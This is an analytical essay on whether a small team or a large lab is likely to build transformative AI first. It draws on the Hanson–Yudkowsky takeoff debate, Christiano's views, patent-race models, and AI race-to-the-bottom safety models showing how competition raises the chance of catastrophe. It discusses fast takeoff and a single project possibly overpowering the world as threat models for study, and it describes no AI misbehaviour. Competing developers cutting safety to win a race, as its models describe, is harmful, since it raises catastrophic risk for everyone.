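The example now supports both sides. A very large reward and 167 years of effort had not been enough, so an important result can stay hidden for a long time. But this one was found after companies had spent billions of dollars on AI, and the first proof is long. A simple proof may still turn up, since computer-written proofs are often much longer than they need to be. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge steered the search toward a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. One person with an idea was enough, but Alpöge worked at one of the largest AI companies and used its model.

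The objection also has a statistical reply. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that the number of AI papers published each month doubled about every two years between 1994 and 2023. If that continues and superintelligence is six years away, nearly 90% of the papers that will appear before it are still unwritten, so it would not be surprising if the decisive one were among them. However, many of the new papers are about language models, and good ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

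The objection doesn't rule out Byrnes's method, but it limits what the method could be. It has to be hard enough to find that thousands of researchers have missed it so far, yet easy enough to develop that a small group can finish before anyone else notices.

### Whether language models would find it first

If the method exists and AI systems take over much of AI research before anyone finds it, the systems may find it themselves, and the companies with the most of them would have the best chance. Byrnes, however, expects language models to remain useful tools for researchers, like search engines and programming software, and not to become researchers themselves. He also wouldn't much care if they did find the method, because he is more worried about what happens afterward.

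This matters a great deal for who gets there first. Claude's part in the Riemann proof went well beyond what a search engine does, which counts against the first answer. Anyone can pay for access to a leading public model, so a team of five may be able to do research that used to take fifty people. But a large project can run far more copies and use its newest model before releasing it. AIs that do research would therefore help both small teams and large projects, and probably large projects more.

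Large projects might also gain by combining the new method with what they already have. Greenblatt expects developers to mix early versions of it with language models, which would make progress smoother and favour whoever has the best language models. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would work. He compares it to a device in a person's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same situation, which he thinks would hinder her understanding more than help it. Greenblatt replied that people do learn by imitation, and that AI developers could find ways to use it even if the brain doesn't. Developers have made reinforcement learning work on top of imitation, so Greenblatt's position seems more likely to be right.

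### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever makes a milder claim than Byrnes. He told Patel that AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, when people tried many things to see what worked, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when they mostly scaled up one recipe. Text for pretraining is finite, so scaling that recipe has to end at some point, and he expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

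Sutskever thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but he says today's models are like a more extreme version of the first. Companies collect every programming problem they can find, generate more, and train models on all of them. The models then do brilliantly on tests, but may still fix one bug by adding a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

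Reinforcement learning as companies usually do it is also wasteful. A model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem before it receives a grade, and the grade then applies equally to every step. People usually notice much sooner that they are on the wrong track. Sutskever thinks a value function, which estimates along the way how well things are going, would save a lot of compute. But he says a model could learn the same things more slowly without one, so this isn't the missing idea. He thinks models lack whatever lets a teenager learn from a tiny fraction of the data a model uses and still avoid many of its mistakes.

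Sutskever has tested a new idea with little compute before. In 2012 he and two colleagues trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, on two gaming graphics cards. He believes that Safe Superintelligence also has enough compute for its research, though he has a financial stake in that claim because he raised billions of dollars on the basis of it.

Sutskever's version also gives less support to the idea of a single small winner. He expects several such systems to appear at about the same time, so a company that found the answer might have only a short lead. He is talking about a company with billions of dollars, so if he is right, the odds improve for neolabs but not very much for the programmer.

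### What the view predicts, and the evidence of 2026

Byrnes makes some predictions that people with other views would not. Even two years or less before superintelligence, the method that leads to it should still look like a minor research topic with a few enthusiasts and little commercial use. Its developers might never sell it, because they would need hardly any money for chips and could spend their time improving it. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train such an AI, and governments would learn very little about these groups by monitoring large data centres.

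These predictions are hard to test in advance. Byrnes would expect there to be no impressive brain-like AI today, but so would someone who thought there was no such idea to find. Greenblatt instead uses investment in AI as evidence. People who expected gradual progress predicted that this investment would be enormous before AI became superintelligent, while Yudkowsky's view gave no reason to expect that. Greenblatt thinks the investment since then should shift the odds by about two to one toward gradual progress, so someone who used to give the two views equal chances would now give Yudkowsky's one in three.

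The results of 2026 are stronger evidence on whether current methods will stall. As Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Claude is a large language model, and it helped to prove something that no human knew how to prove. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had reported an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts have since worked through. If imitation limits language models to existing human knowledge, the companies have found a way past that limit, at least in mathematics.

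A commenter on Byrnes's post had already suggested how this might happen. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for any proof that Lean accepts, so the model doesn't need a human example to imitate. Byrnes stood by his view that language models get nearly all their power from imitation, and said everyone would find out soon. So far the commenter looks closer to the truth.

Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check the answer. Byrnes's own example of something language models will never do is found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. No program can check a business plan the way Lean checks a proof, and Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof. The proof is therefore strong evidence against a general ceiling on language models, but weaker evidence that they can run long projects in the real world by themselves.

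The effect on the odds can still be large. In the earlier example, a 70% chance that the current approach succeeds left everyone outside the large projects with an 18% chance. If the results of 2026 raise the 70% to 85%, that 18% falls to 9%.

Byrnes could be right about superintelligence, and a large project could still build transformative AI first. He expects language models to become better, cheaper and far more widespread before the new method arrives, probably 5 to 25 years from 2025. If language models become transformative in that time, the small team with the better idea will come second, even if its system is much more powerful.

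## The case that no project gets far ahead

The economist Robin Hanson expects the leading AI project to be only slightly ahead of the others, because he thinks AI will improve the way most technologies have, through thousands of modest inventions by people who learn from one another. People who bet on the richest company or on a brilliant small team, by contrast, usually expect somebody to get well ahead.

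### Hanson's argument

Hanson gave a short version of the argument in 2016, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo made sudden progress at the board game Go. He starts with ordinary companies, where most of the value comes from many small improvements, which people usually find through detailed practice rather than abstract theory. A small team that works in secret and shares little with its rivals can sometimes make a single invention that transforms a product, but such inventions are rare.

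He then argues that countries grow more steadily than companies, because a country contains many teams and no single invention matters nearly as much to its economy as it might to one product. A company can do well by keeping an invention to itself, but a country would badly harm itself if it stopped exchanging ideas with the rest of the world.

Hanson thinks general AI, meaning software nearly as good as people at almost all the mental work that matters to an economy, would resemble a country more than a product. Software with a wide range of uses, such as an operating system and its tools, already takes much larger teams than narrow software, and most programmers build with tools shared with many other teams. So he expects the first general AI to come from a great many teams, probably in a great many firms, with none very far ahead.

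A hypothetical example shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose ten teams each find one improvement a month, and each improvement makes training 2% more efficient. A team that used only its own ideas would be 27% more efficient after a year. If all ten shared everything, and no two found the same thing, each would be almost eleven times as efficient as at the start. A team that used everyone else's ideas but published none of its own would end the year 27% ahead of the other nine, but they could close that gap in about six weeks at their usual pace.

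Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Hanson raised it in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In 1962 Engelbart proposed to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not sped up the team's work enough for it to build the next tools much faster, and that an AI able to redesign itself could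 be different.

Hanson expects larger leads when competitors have very unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks and shared standards make leads smaller. He also notes that with more competitors, the best one beats the second best by less but beats the average by more. So even if no project is far ahead of the next one, a typical small team can be too far behind to catch up.

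Hanson's argument is also stronger against one project taking over the world than against a small team being first. In 2008 he imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its system's effectiveness. That would multiply its power by about a million, which he thought was still nowhere near enough to outgrow everyone else combined. But a team would need only ten such doublings to overtake a company with a thousand times its compute, if it could keep them all secret. Hanson would say that even ten in a row is wildly optimistic.

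### Yudkowsky's reply

Much of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether intelligence comes mostly from architecture or from content. Architecture is a mind's basic design, and content is the mass of smaller, separable things it has learned or been given. Hanson thinks intelligence comes mostly from content, which takes many people a long time to accumulate. Yudkowsky thinks it comes mostly from architecture, which depends on a few deep insights. He estimated that about ten insights were still missing, and perhaps only one or two, so a small, secretive team could find them.

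His favourite evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and people. Their brains are similar, yet only people can do physics, so he concludes that some fairly small change in design must have made an enormous difference. Hanson answers that the important change was language, which let people pass on what they had learned. He argues that people outdid chimpanzees because they had culture to build on, and that a new AI would need to inherit a great deal of that culture too.

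Yudkowsky also doubted that AI systems could share much of what they learned or improved. In 2008 researchers were trying many incompatible designs, and nobody could buy a package of knowledge and plug it into a new program. Even two copies of the same program, he wrote, might form different internal concepts after seeing the same apple and then be unable to exchange thoughts about it. If an AI improved its own code, the change would be hard to transfer to an AI with another design, so the first AI would keep most of the benefit. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with a confusing variety of designs and then settle on a common form, as cars did after some early ones ran on steam. Once that happens, people can share parts and improvements.

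Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about specialized AIs. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect a large population of AIs, each good at a few jobs, that together could do everything. He compared this to expecting a global economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He thought an AI able to do original biology research would need so many general abilities that it could also learn many other jobs.

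When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky said he expected the decisive event to be the first prototype that really works, rather than an industry gradually reaching some level of quality. Hanson said the lone genius with a grand theory was an attractive fantasy, and that real innovation seldom happens that way. Both lost supporters as more of the audience became undecided, but Hanson won in the sense that he lost seven votes and Yudkowsky lost thirteen.

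### What the Go programs showed

AlphaGo gave them something concrete to argue about. After DeepMind released its successor, AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that events were supporting his side. AlphaGo Zero used one neural network where its predecessor had used two. It learned without any human games, and after three days of playing against itself it was better than any person. DeepMind had built a stronger program by discarding what people had learned about Go over centuries.

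Yudkowsky also thought DeepMind shouldn't have been able to get so far ahead if Hanson was right. In Hanson's view, adapting AI to a new field takes many components, which come from many companies and are available to everyone. AlphaGo Zero needed hardly any such components. If nobody else could build it, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's unusual expertise. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself.

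Hanson answered that Go is narrow. His argument allows for a small team making a big jump in a single product, and a Go program has about the scope of an ordinary software product. Programmers have long had simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. He said that most real problems require complicated combinations of many simple tools.

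A reader objected that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. Earlier Go programs depended on complicated combinations of parts, and DeepMind had improved performance by removing them. Two years later, Hanson conceded that AlphaGo was a lump, meaning an unusually large single advance, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. But he thought it was no larger than other lumps in the previous seventy years of computing.

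Hanson has the stronger argument about Go itself. DeepMind also belonged to Google, so its success is better evidence of what a rich laboratory can do than of what a small team can. Language models are a harder case for him because they aren't narrow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design with a lot of compute beat all sorts of specialised programs. Hanson had written in 2017 that the best evidence would be the complexity of broad, capable systems. The basic design of a language model is fairly simple, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But the model is also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which is very much what Hanson meant by content.

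### Christiano's argument that the industry comes first

Hanson thought that computer copies of human brains would probably arrive before AI of the kind people are now building, which made his version of the argument seem less relevant as machine learning advanced. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later debate, Paul Christiano has since become the leading defender of gradual progress. Christiano expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it ever doubles within one year. He gives roughly a one-in-three chance that change will be faster than that.

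In discussions with Yudkowsky and others in 2021, Christiano used the Wright brothers to explain why a small team is unlikely to change the world by itself. The brothers were two people with a workshop who built the first successful aeroplane, but it was nearly useless. Aeroplanes mattered to the world only after others had made them much better, and flying grew into an industry in the process. Christiano thinks the Wrights had so few competitors largely because the first aeroplane was worth so little.

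He combines two regularities. Making something valuable usually takes a great deal of work, and more people work on a technology when it promises large rewards. Together they lead to the objection that in a field as crowded as machine learning, somebody would probably have already found a simple idea with a huge effect. Steven Byrnes tries to answer this objection.

If this is right, a small team might build the AI equivalent of the Wright Flyer and still not build the first transformative system. Its crude version would show that the idea works, and a competitive industry would then make most of the improvements. Unless the first version could already transform the world, larger groups would probably overtake the team.

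Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said that the work sometimes takes only 20 or 200 people, and that groups of core researchers often don't get much better beyond about 50. To rule out a small winner, Christiano would have to add that transformative AI costs something like $100 billion, that several groups will spend $10 billion first, and that spending that much already brings large benefits. Nobody knows the total cost yet. The other two conditions largely hold for language models, since several companies have spent far more than $10 billion and their customers pay billions for the results. They might not hold for a different method, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

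Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the more basic objection that the laws of physics don't depend on how important people find an invention. The first nuclear bomb destroyed a city because of how chain reactions work, and the weakness of early steam engines would have been a poor guide to its power. Likewise, he argued, someone who wants to know how powerful the first general AI will be should study intelligence rather than the history of technology.

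Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the history could still be informative. If new discoveries in many different fields rarely have a large effect immediately, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is. As an illustration, Shah started with about a 5% chance of such an effect, and he saw nothing about AI that should change this much. He might have changed his mind if general intelligence had seemed as different from today's neural networks as a nuclear bomb is from gunpowder. Bensinger and Yudkowsky think something like that is true, and their disagreement with Shah and Christiano depends heavily on it.

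### How the predictions fared

In 2023 a reviewer went through the roughly 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and picked out predictions that later events had tested. The main ones were these:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky looks right so far |
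| Will it be easy to transfer what one AI has learned to another? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson was right |
| Will an improvement to one AI also help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson was right |
| Does progress depend on having a lot of compute? | Not much | To a large extent | Hanson was right |
| Will AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Not much of it | Yes | Unclear |
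| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Depends on the interpretation |

The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall, but said that someone who weighted the questions differently could call it a draw. Yudkowsky's worst miss was probably his guess that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. One reader defended him by suggesting, though nobody can test it, that researchers in 2008 might have got quite far with the computers they had if they had known about the transformer.

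Readers disagreed most about the third question. Some thought Yudkowsky had won it, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their parameters, but generally only if both started from the same partly trained model. Others pointed out that people regularly attach language models to image models, and that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on GPT-4's answers.

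However, who gets ahead depends more on whether people can copy methods than on whether AIs can exchange thoughts, and Hanson's case is clearly stronger on copying. Designs did converge on the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with language, images and speech, in a rival's model as well as in the inventor's.

Hanson's worst miss, which the table omits, came in 2008, when he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Developers have since come much closer to this than he expected, though the data is largely text that people wrote. Yudkowsky has said that reality turned out even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own view was, because such simple systems became so general. He has also said he was surprised by how much they improved with more compute.

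In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. After the results of 2026, that looks far too long. The mistake is related to his argument about small innovations. He reasoned that if progress comes in small steps and the goal is still distant, nobody will reach it soon. But small steps can follow one another quickly, so the race could end soon without anyone having had a large lead.

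### Small leads, but few leaders

Hanson expected a great many firms near the front, but there are only a handful. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, counted four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), he estimated in February that the best open models were about six months behind, a much smaller gap than he and many other experts would have expected given how much more money the leading American companies have. He suspected that public tests somewhat overstated how good the open models were. Raschka's estimate of the gap in December was about half as long.

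Lambert also says that Chinese laboratories openly build on one another's work, and that researchers in Silicon Valley chat with friends at other companies about the latest technical secrets. Hanson predicted this sort of leakage, and it helps to explain why the leaders are so close together. If they stay this close, something as minor as the date of a training run may decide which of them is first.

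The cost of compute is the most likely reason there are so few leaders, which leakage doesn't explain. Ideas can spread to thousands of researchers for almost nothing, but very few organisations can pay for a training run at the frontier. Hanson includes unequal resources in his list of what makes leads larger, and in 2011 he said future AIs would owe their abilities mainly to content and compute. If compute is that important and that expensive, it would be surprising to find many firms at the front.

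A frontier model depends on chips from other companies, programming tools that thousands of people wrote, published research and text by millions of authors. In that sense, a great many people build each one. But one company trains the model and decides what to do with it, so a system with something like a country's range of abilities can still be one firm's product. Hanson's comparison with countries describes where the ideas come from better than it describes who controls the result.

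### What would change Hanson's mind

In 2016 Hanson said that to be persuaded AI is an exception, he would want a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, including how useful and general each one was, what it cost, how large the team was and how much the team shared. If some group of AI programs had unusually large and general advances, the data could be used to estimate the chance that one small team would end up with a large share of the world's AI. He told AI Impacts that his view could also change if he saw good examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence of important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates.

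He has offered some rough data of his own. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from the early nineteenth century on, and even the largest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. In academic research, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and this looks much the same in every field. But citations are a doubtful measure of how useful an idea is to someone building AI, because a paper can get thousands of them without making any system much better.

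A commenter on Hanson's 2016 post found a small example of the kind of record Hanson wanted. It came from the developer of a program that had just beaten the best human players of Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The developer had published how much each change over the last year improved the program. In total it gained about 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Two changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many small ones made up the rest.

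Nobody seems to have assembled the broad dataset Hanson asked for. The closest is probably the work by Epoch AI and others on how much compute particular improvements save in training language models. That work can show whether a few ideas account for most of the gain, but it covers only one kind of software and doesn't record how large the teams were or how much they shared.

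## How many small teams would match one large one

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a similar problem, in which several companies race to make an invention and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. In the simplest models, each company has a success rate, meaning its chance of success per unit of time, given that nobody has succeeded yet. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that this rate depends only on how much the company invests in research.

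Suppose a team has a success rate of 1% a year and all its rivals together have 9%. In any month the rivals are nine times as likely to succeed as the team, so the team has a 10% chance of being first. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) gives the general rule that a contender's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The average wait until someone succeeds is one divided by that sum, or ten years in this case. If the problem were twice as hard for everyone, the average wait would double, but the team's chance would still be 10%.

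### A worked example

A simple formula for a project's success rate is h = a·x^β, where x is the budget, a reflects how easy the problem is, and β sets the returns to scale. If β is 1, doubling the budget doubles the success rate. If β is 0.5, doubling the budget multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, and if β is 1.5, by about 2.8. A project with k times a small team's budget has k^β times the team's success rate, so it takes k^β small teams to match it.

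Take one large project with 1,000 times the budget of a small team, which is roughly the ratio between OpenAI and a laboratory with 1,700 chips, and let 100 small teams compete with it. (These numbers, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrations and not estimates.)

| β | Small teams needed to match the large project | Joint chance of 100 small teams | Chance of each small team |
|---|---|---|---|
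| 0.5 | about 32 | 76% | 0.76% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9% | 0.09% |
| 1.5 | about 31,600 | 0.3% | 0.003% |

With β = 0.5, the large project is 32 times as likely to win as any single small team, but it still loses three times out of four. An investor who could back only one contender should therefore choose the large project, even though the winner would probably be a small team.

The chance that one of the small teams reaches transformative AI first depends much more on β than on the number of teams. Doubling the small teams from 100 to 200 raises that chance from 76% to 86% at β = 0.5, and from 9% to 17% at β = 1. If there were five large projects instead of one, each with 1,000 times a small team's budget, the chance for 100 small teams at β = 0.5 would fall from 76% to 39%.

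### Whether a large project has to suffer from its size

A β of 0.5 means a large project gets very little for most of its money. If it split its budget among 1,000 independent teams, it would have the success rate of 1,000 small teams instead of 32. Even fifty teams, each with twenty times a small team's budget, would together match about 224 small teams, and the chance that one of the 100 outsiders gets there first would drop to 31%. So anyone who believes in a low β has to explain why large projects don't split up this way.

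One possible explanation is the pressure inside a large company to stay with a single approach. But a company that really let its teams work independently would come close to β = 1 however large it grew. Vickers describes a model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in which a planner runs the whole field, first picking the size of research unit that makes progress cheapest and then deciding how many units to fund.

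If β is above 1, small teams have a better chance of success if they merge. At β = 1.5, the 100 teams have a combined chance of 0.3% if they work separately and about 3% if they pool their budgets.

A single β probably can't describe contenders of every size. OpenAI has more than 200,000 times as many chips as a programmer who rents eight, yet at β = 0.5 about 470 such programmers would be as likely to be first as OpenAI. That is hard to believe, because some experiments surely can't be done with eight chips. In Loury's model, returns to scale may increase while a budget is small, but beyond some point they always diminish. If they do increase at first, each dollar buys the largest chance of success at some intermediate size. If AI research works like this, the contenders to take seriously are laboratories large enough to run proper experiments but not much larger, and a thousand lone programmers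 might add very little.

Competitors may also change their budgets in response to one another. In Loury's model, each company commits its whole research budget at the start. When more rivals enter, each company invests less because it is less likely to win, though the first success still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed only this assumption in *Market Structure And Innovation*. Their companies pay a fixed cost at the start, then keep paying until one of them succeeds. More rivals then make every company spend at a higher rate, partly because the race is shorter and no company expects to pay that rate for long.

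AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they reserve data centres years ahead but pay salaries every month. A large project could therefore respond to 100 small teams by spending either less or more. These models assume identical companies, so they are only a rough guide to how a much larger one would behave. The effect on the odds may be modest, though. If the large project doubled its budget, the small teams' chance of being first would fall from 76% to 69%.

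### Duplication, minimum costs and copying

Adding up success rates only makes sense if the teams' chances are independent. Researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so many teams will probably try the same things. If the 100 teams pursue only ten distinct approaches, and a second team on the same approach adds nothing, they count as ten teams and their joint chance falls from 76% to about 24%. If the large project is also working on five of those approaches, the small teams count as only five, and their chance is about 14%.

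Vickers found that fewer companies stay in the race when rivals' prospects are linked. If the links are perfect, so that an approach works either for everyone or for no one, the race is much like one without luck, and the contender with the most money would win. Small teams therefore gain a lot from being different from the large project and from one another, and 100 copies of a neolab would be worth much less than ten unusual laboratories.

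The last step may also have a minimum cost. Suppose training the finished system costs $200 million. Safe Superintelligence's $8 billion would cover that, but Noeri's $110 million would not. If 70 of the original 100 teams could not raise the money, the other 30 would have a joint chance of 49% instead of 76%. If none of the 100 could raise it, their chance would be zero, however good they were at finding ideas.

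A team can try to raise the money after finding the idea, but the idea may leak in the meantime. Suppose the team needs 12 months to scale up, while a large project that already has the chips needs only 3 months once it learns of the idea. Suppose also that the chance of a leak is the same every month, and that a leak takes 12 months on average. The team wins if nothing leaks in the first nine months, because after that the large project no longer has time to catch up. The chance of this is e^(−9/12), or about 47%, which lowers the small teams' chance from the original 76% to about 36%.

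The small teams would still have found the idea in 76% of cases, but they would have trained the first system in only 36%, so the answer depends heavily on what "first" means. With both duplication and copying, the 24% falls to about 11%.

This correction depends heavily on how quickly ideas leak, which varies a lot in practice. If leaks came after six months on average, the 36% would fall to 17%, and if they came after two years it would rise to 52%. A team that could scale up in three months or less wouldn't have to worry about leaks, and Byrnes expects something like this for brain-like AI. If he is right that the method would need few chips, a small team would avoid the minimum cost and could scale up before a rival had time to copy it.

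### When progress accumulates

In Loury's race, a team that has worked for ten years has the same chance of success next month as one that started yesterday. As Doraszelski (2003) points out, what companies have learned from past research does not affect their current effort in such race models. This is a poor description of building a frontier model, where a laboratory needs working code, data, trained staff and the results of earlier experiments, though it may be a fair one of waiting for a single sudden insight.

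The small teams' odds can fall sharply when progress accumulates. Suppose transformative AI requires two successive discoveries and nobody publishes anything, so the winner has to make both. With β = 0.5 for each discovery, the chance that one of the 100 small teams wins falls from 76% to about 20%. With three discoveries, it is about 3%. Some small team will often be lucky once, but the same team is much less likely to be lucky again before the large project finishes.

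But if everyone learns of each discovery immediately, all the contenders start the last step together, and the small teams are back at 76%. So leaks can help small teams as well as hurt them. As Bostrom noted, small teams do best when most of the earlier progress is public and only the last step stays secret.

#### Giving up when behind

Contenders who see that they are behind can also drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, examines when this happens. It argues that Loury's model does not really describe a race, because no company in the model can pull ahead.

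In one of their examples, two companies gain experience at the same speed, and more experience means a higher success rate. The research would be profitable for one company but not for two. If one starts even slightly earlier, the other gives up at once, although its chance of winning would have been almost as good. This is because the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The leader will certainly stay from then on, so the follower would lose money by staying too. Both companies can work this out in advance, so the follower has no reason to begin.

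This changes when the follower can overtake the leader, which economists call leapfrogging. Fudenberg and his colleagues describe a two-stage race in which companies must make a preliminary invention and then develop it. A company that is behind in the first stage may get lucky and finish that stage first. Its success rate then jumps, and the former leader may be the one that drops out.

Secrecy can also make leapfrogging possible. In another example, each of two companies chooses in every period whether to stop, move one step forward, or move two steps at more than twice the cost. Neither sees the other's choice until afterwards. If the companies are level and not too far from the end, both move as fast as they can. A company that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to the cheaper pace of one step per period.

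A company one step behind has a small chance of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 10, a slow period costs 0.9 and a fast one costs 2. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. The leader wants to save money by moving slowly, but if it always did, the follower would move fast and catch up. So both have to choose at random, with the leader moving slowly 40% of the time and the follower moving fast 22% of the time and otherwise giving up. When the leader is slow and the follower is fast, they finish together and each wins half the time, so the follower's overall chance is only about 4%. That chance would shrink if companies could see each other's moves sooner.

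According to Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, which side discourages the other depends on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress, as well as on how far it has to go. A small team with a much more efficient method might therefore count as the leader even though it has further to go. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it in the opening stage at most. But Harris and Vickers assumed that luck played no part and that both sides knew everything relevant, which makes giving up far more attractive than it would be in AI research.

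Adding uncertainty made the results less extreme. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that isn't far behind stays in the contest because it can try a risky move that might put it in front. Working on an approach that the large projects consider hopeless is a similar gamble for a small team, which would almost certainly stay behind if it copied their approach.

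On this theory, it is slightly surprising that anyone funds the neolabs. FutureSearch expects them to be years behind in training frontier models, so they should have been discouraged long ago. Their investors may believe that an important idea is still missing, in which case the first stage is not over and the leaders' experience with language models may matter little. Or the investors may not expect the winner to take everything. A laboratory that comes fifth can still sell its technology or be bought, whereas the loser of a patent race typically gets nothing. The second explanation fits the facts just as well, so investment in neolabs is only weak evidence that leapfrogging is likely.

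### More racers and less caution

So far, the contenders have only had to decide how much to spend, but they may also be able to go faster by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a random ability to build AI, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

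A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A large μ means ability matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, they all choose the same level of safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by about d/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by d. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e·n). If this formula gives more than 1, every team is completely safe. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level each one chooses.

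If everyone knows everyone's ability, the best team always wins, but its safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads the second team by 0.3 and e is 1. The second team gets nothing from losing, so it would cut its safety if that let it win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, so that the second team could overtake it only by giving up safety entirely. The probability of disaster is then 70%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

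With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row because the leader has closer rivals. Knowledge also makes a disaster more likely, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. But if teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, more teams can make a disaster less likely, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

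In a race between one giant and many small teams, the leader's margin matters more than the number of teams. If the giant is far ahead and everyone knows it, it can be completely safe, and adding a hundred more teams far behind it makes no difference. The danger comes from small teams that are close, or that the giant believes are close. Armstrong and his colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nobody's ability, because they did not know how hard AI would be. The leading companies have since learned a good deal about one another from public rankings of models, so the bottom row of the table is probably closer to their situation now.

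#### A model of prizes and shared danger

The model of Armstrong and his colleagues doesn't include time, since each team chooses its level of safety once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies over a period in which AI goes from automating programmers to surpassing the best human scientists. Each company decides what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Going faster makes a company more likely to win a commercial prize, but it leaves everyone less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

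Gan finds that, with three companies, a company would accept a month of delay only if it reduced the danger by about 8.3 percentage points. He measures danger by adding up the monthly risks, which isn't quite the same as the final probability. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each company counting just a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from competition for the prize. Under a common rule that took account of all three companies' interests, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough to accept the delay.

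In his main example, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. With two racing companies the chance is 53%, and with four it is 81%. If only one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two slow down a little and the chance is still 57%.

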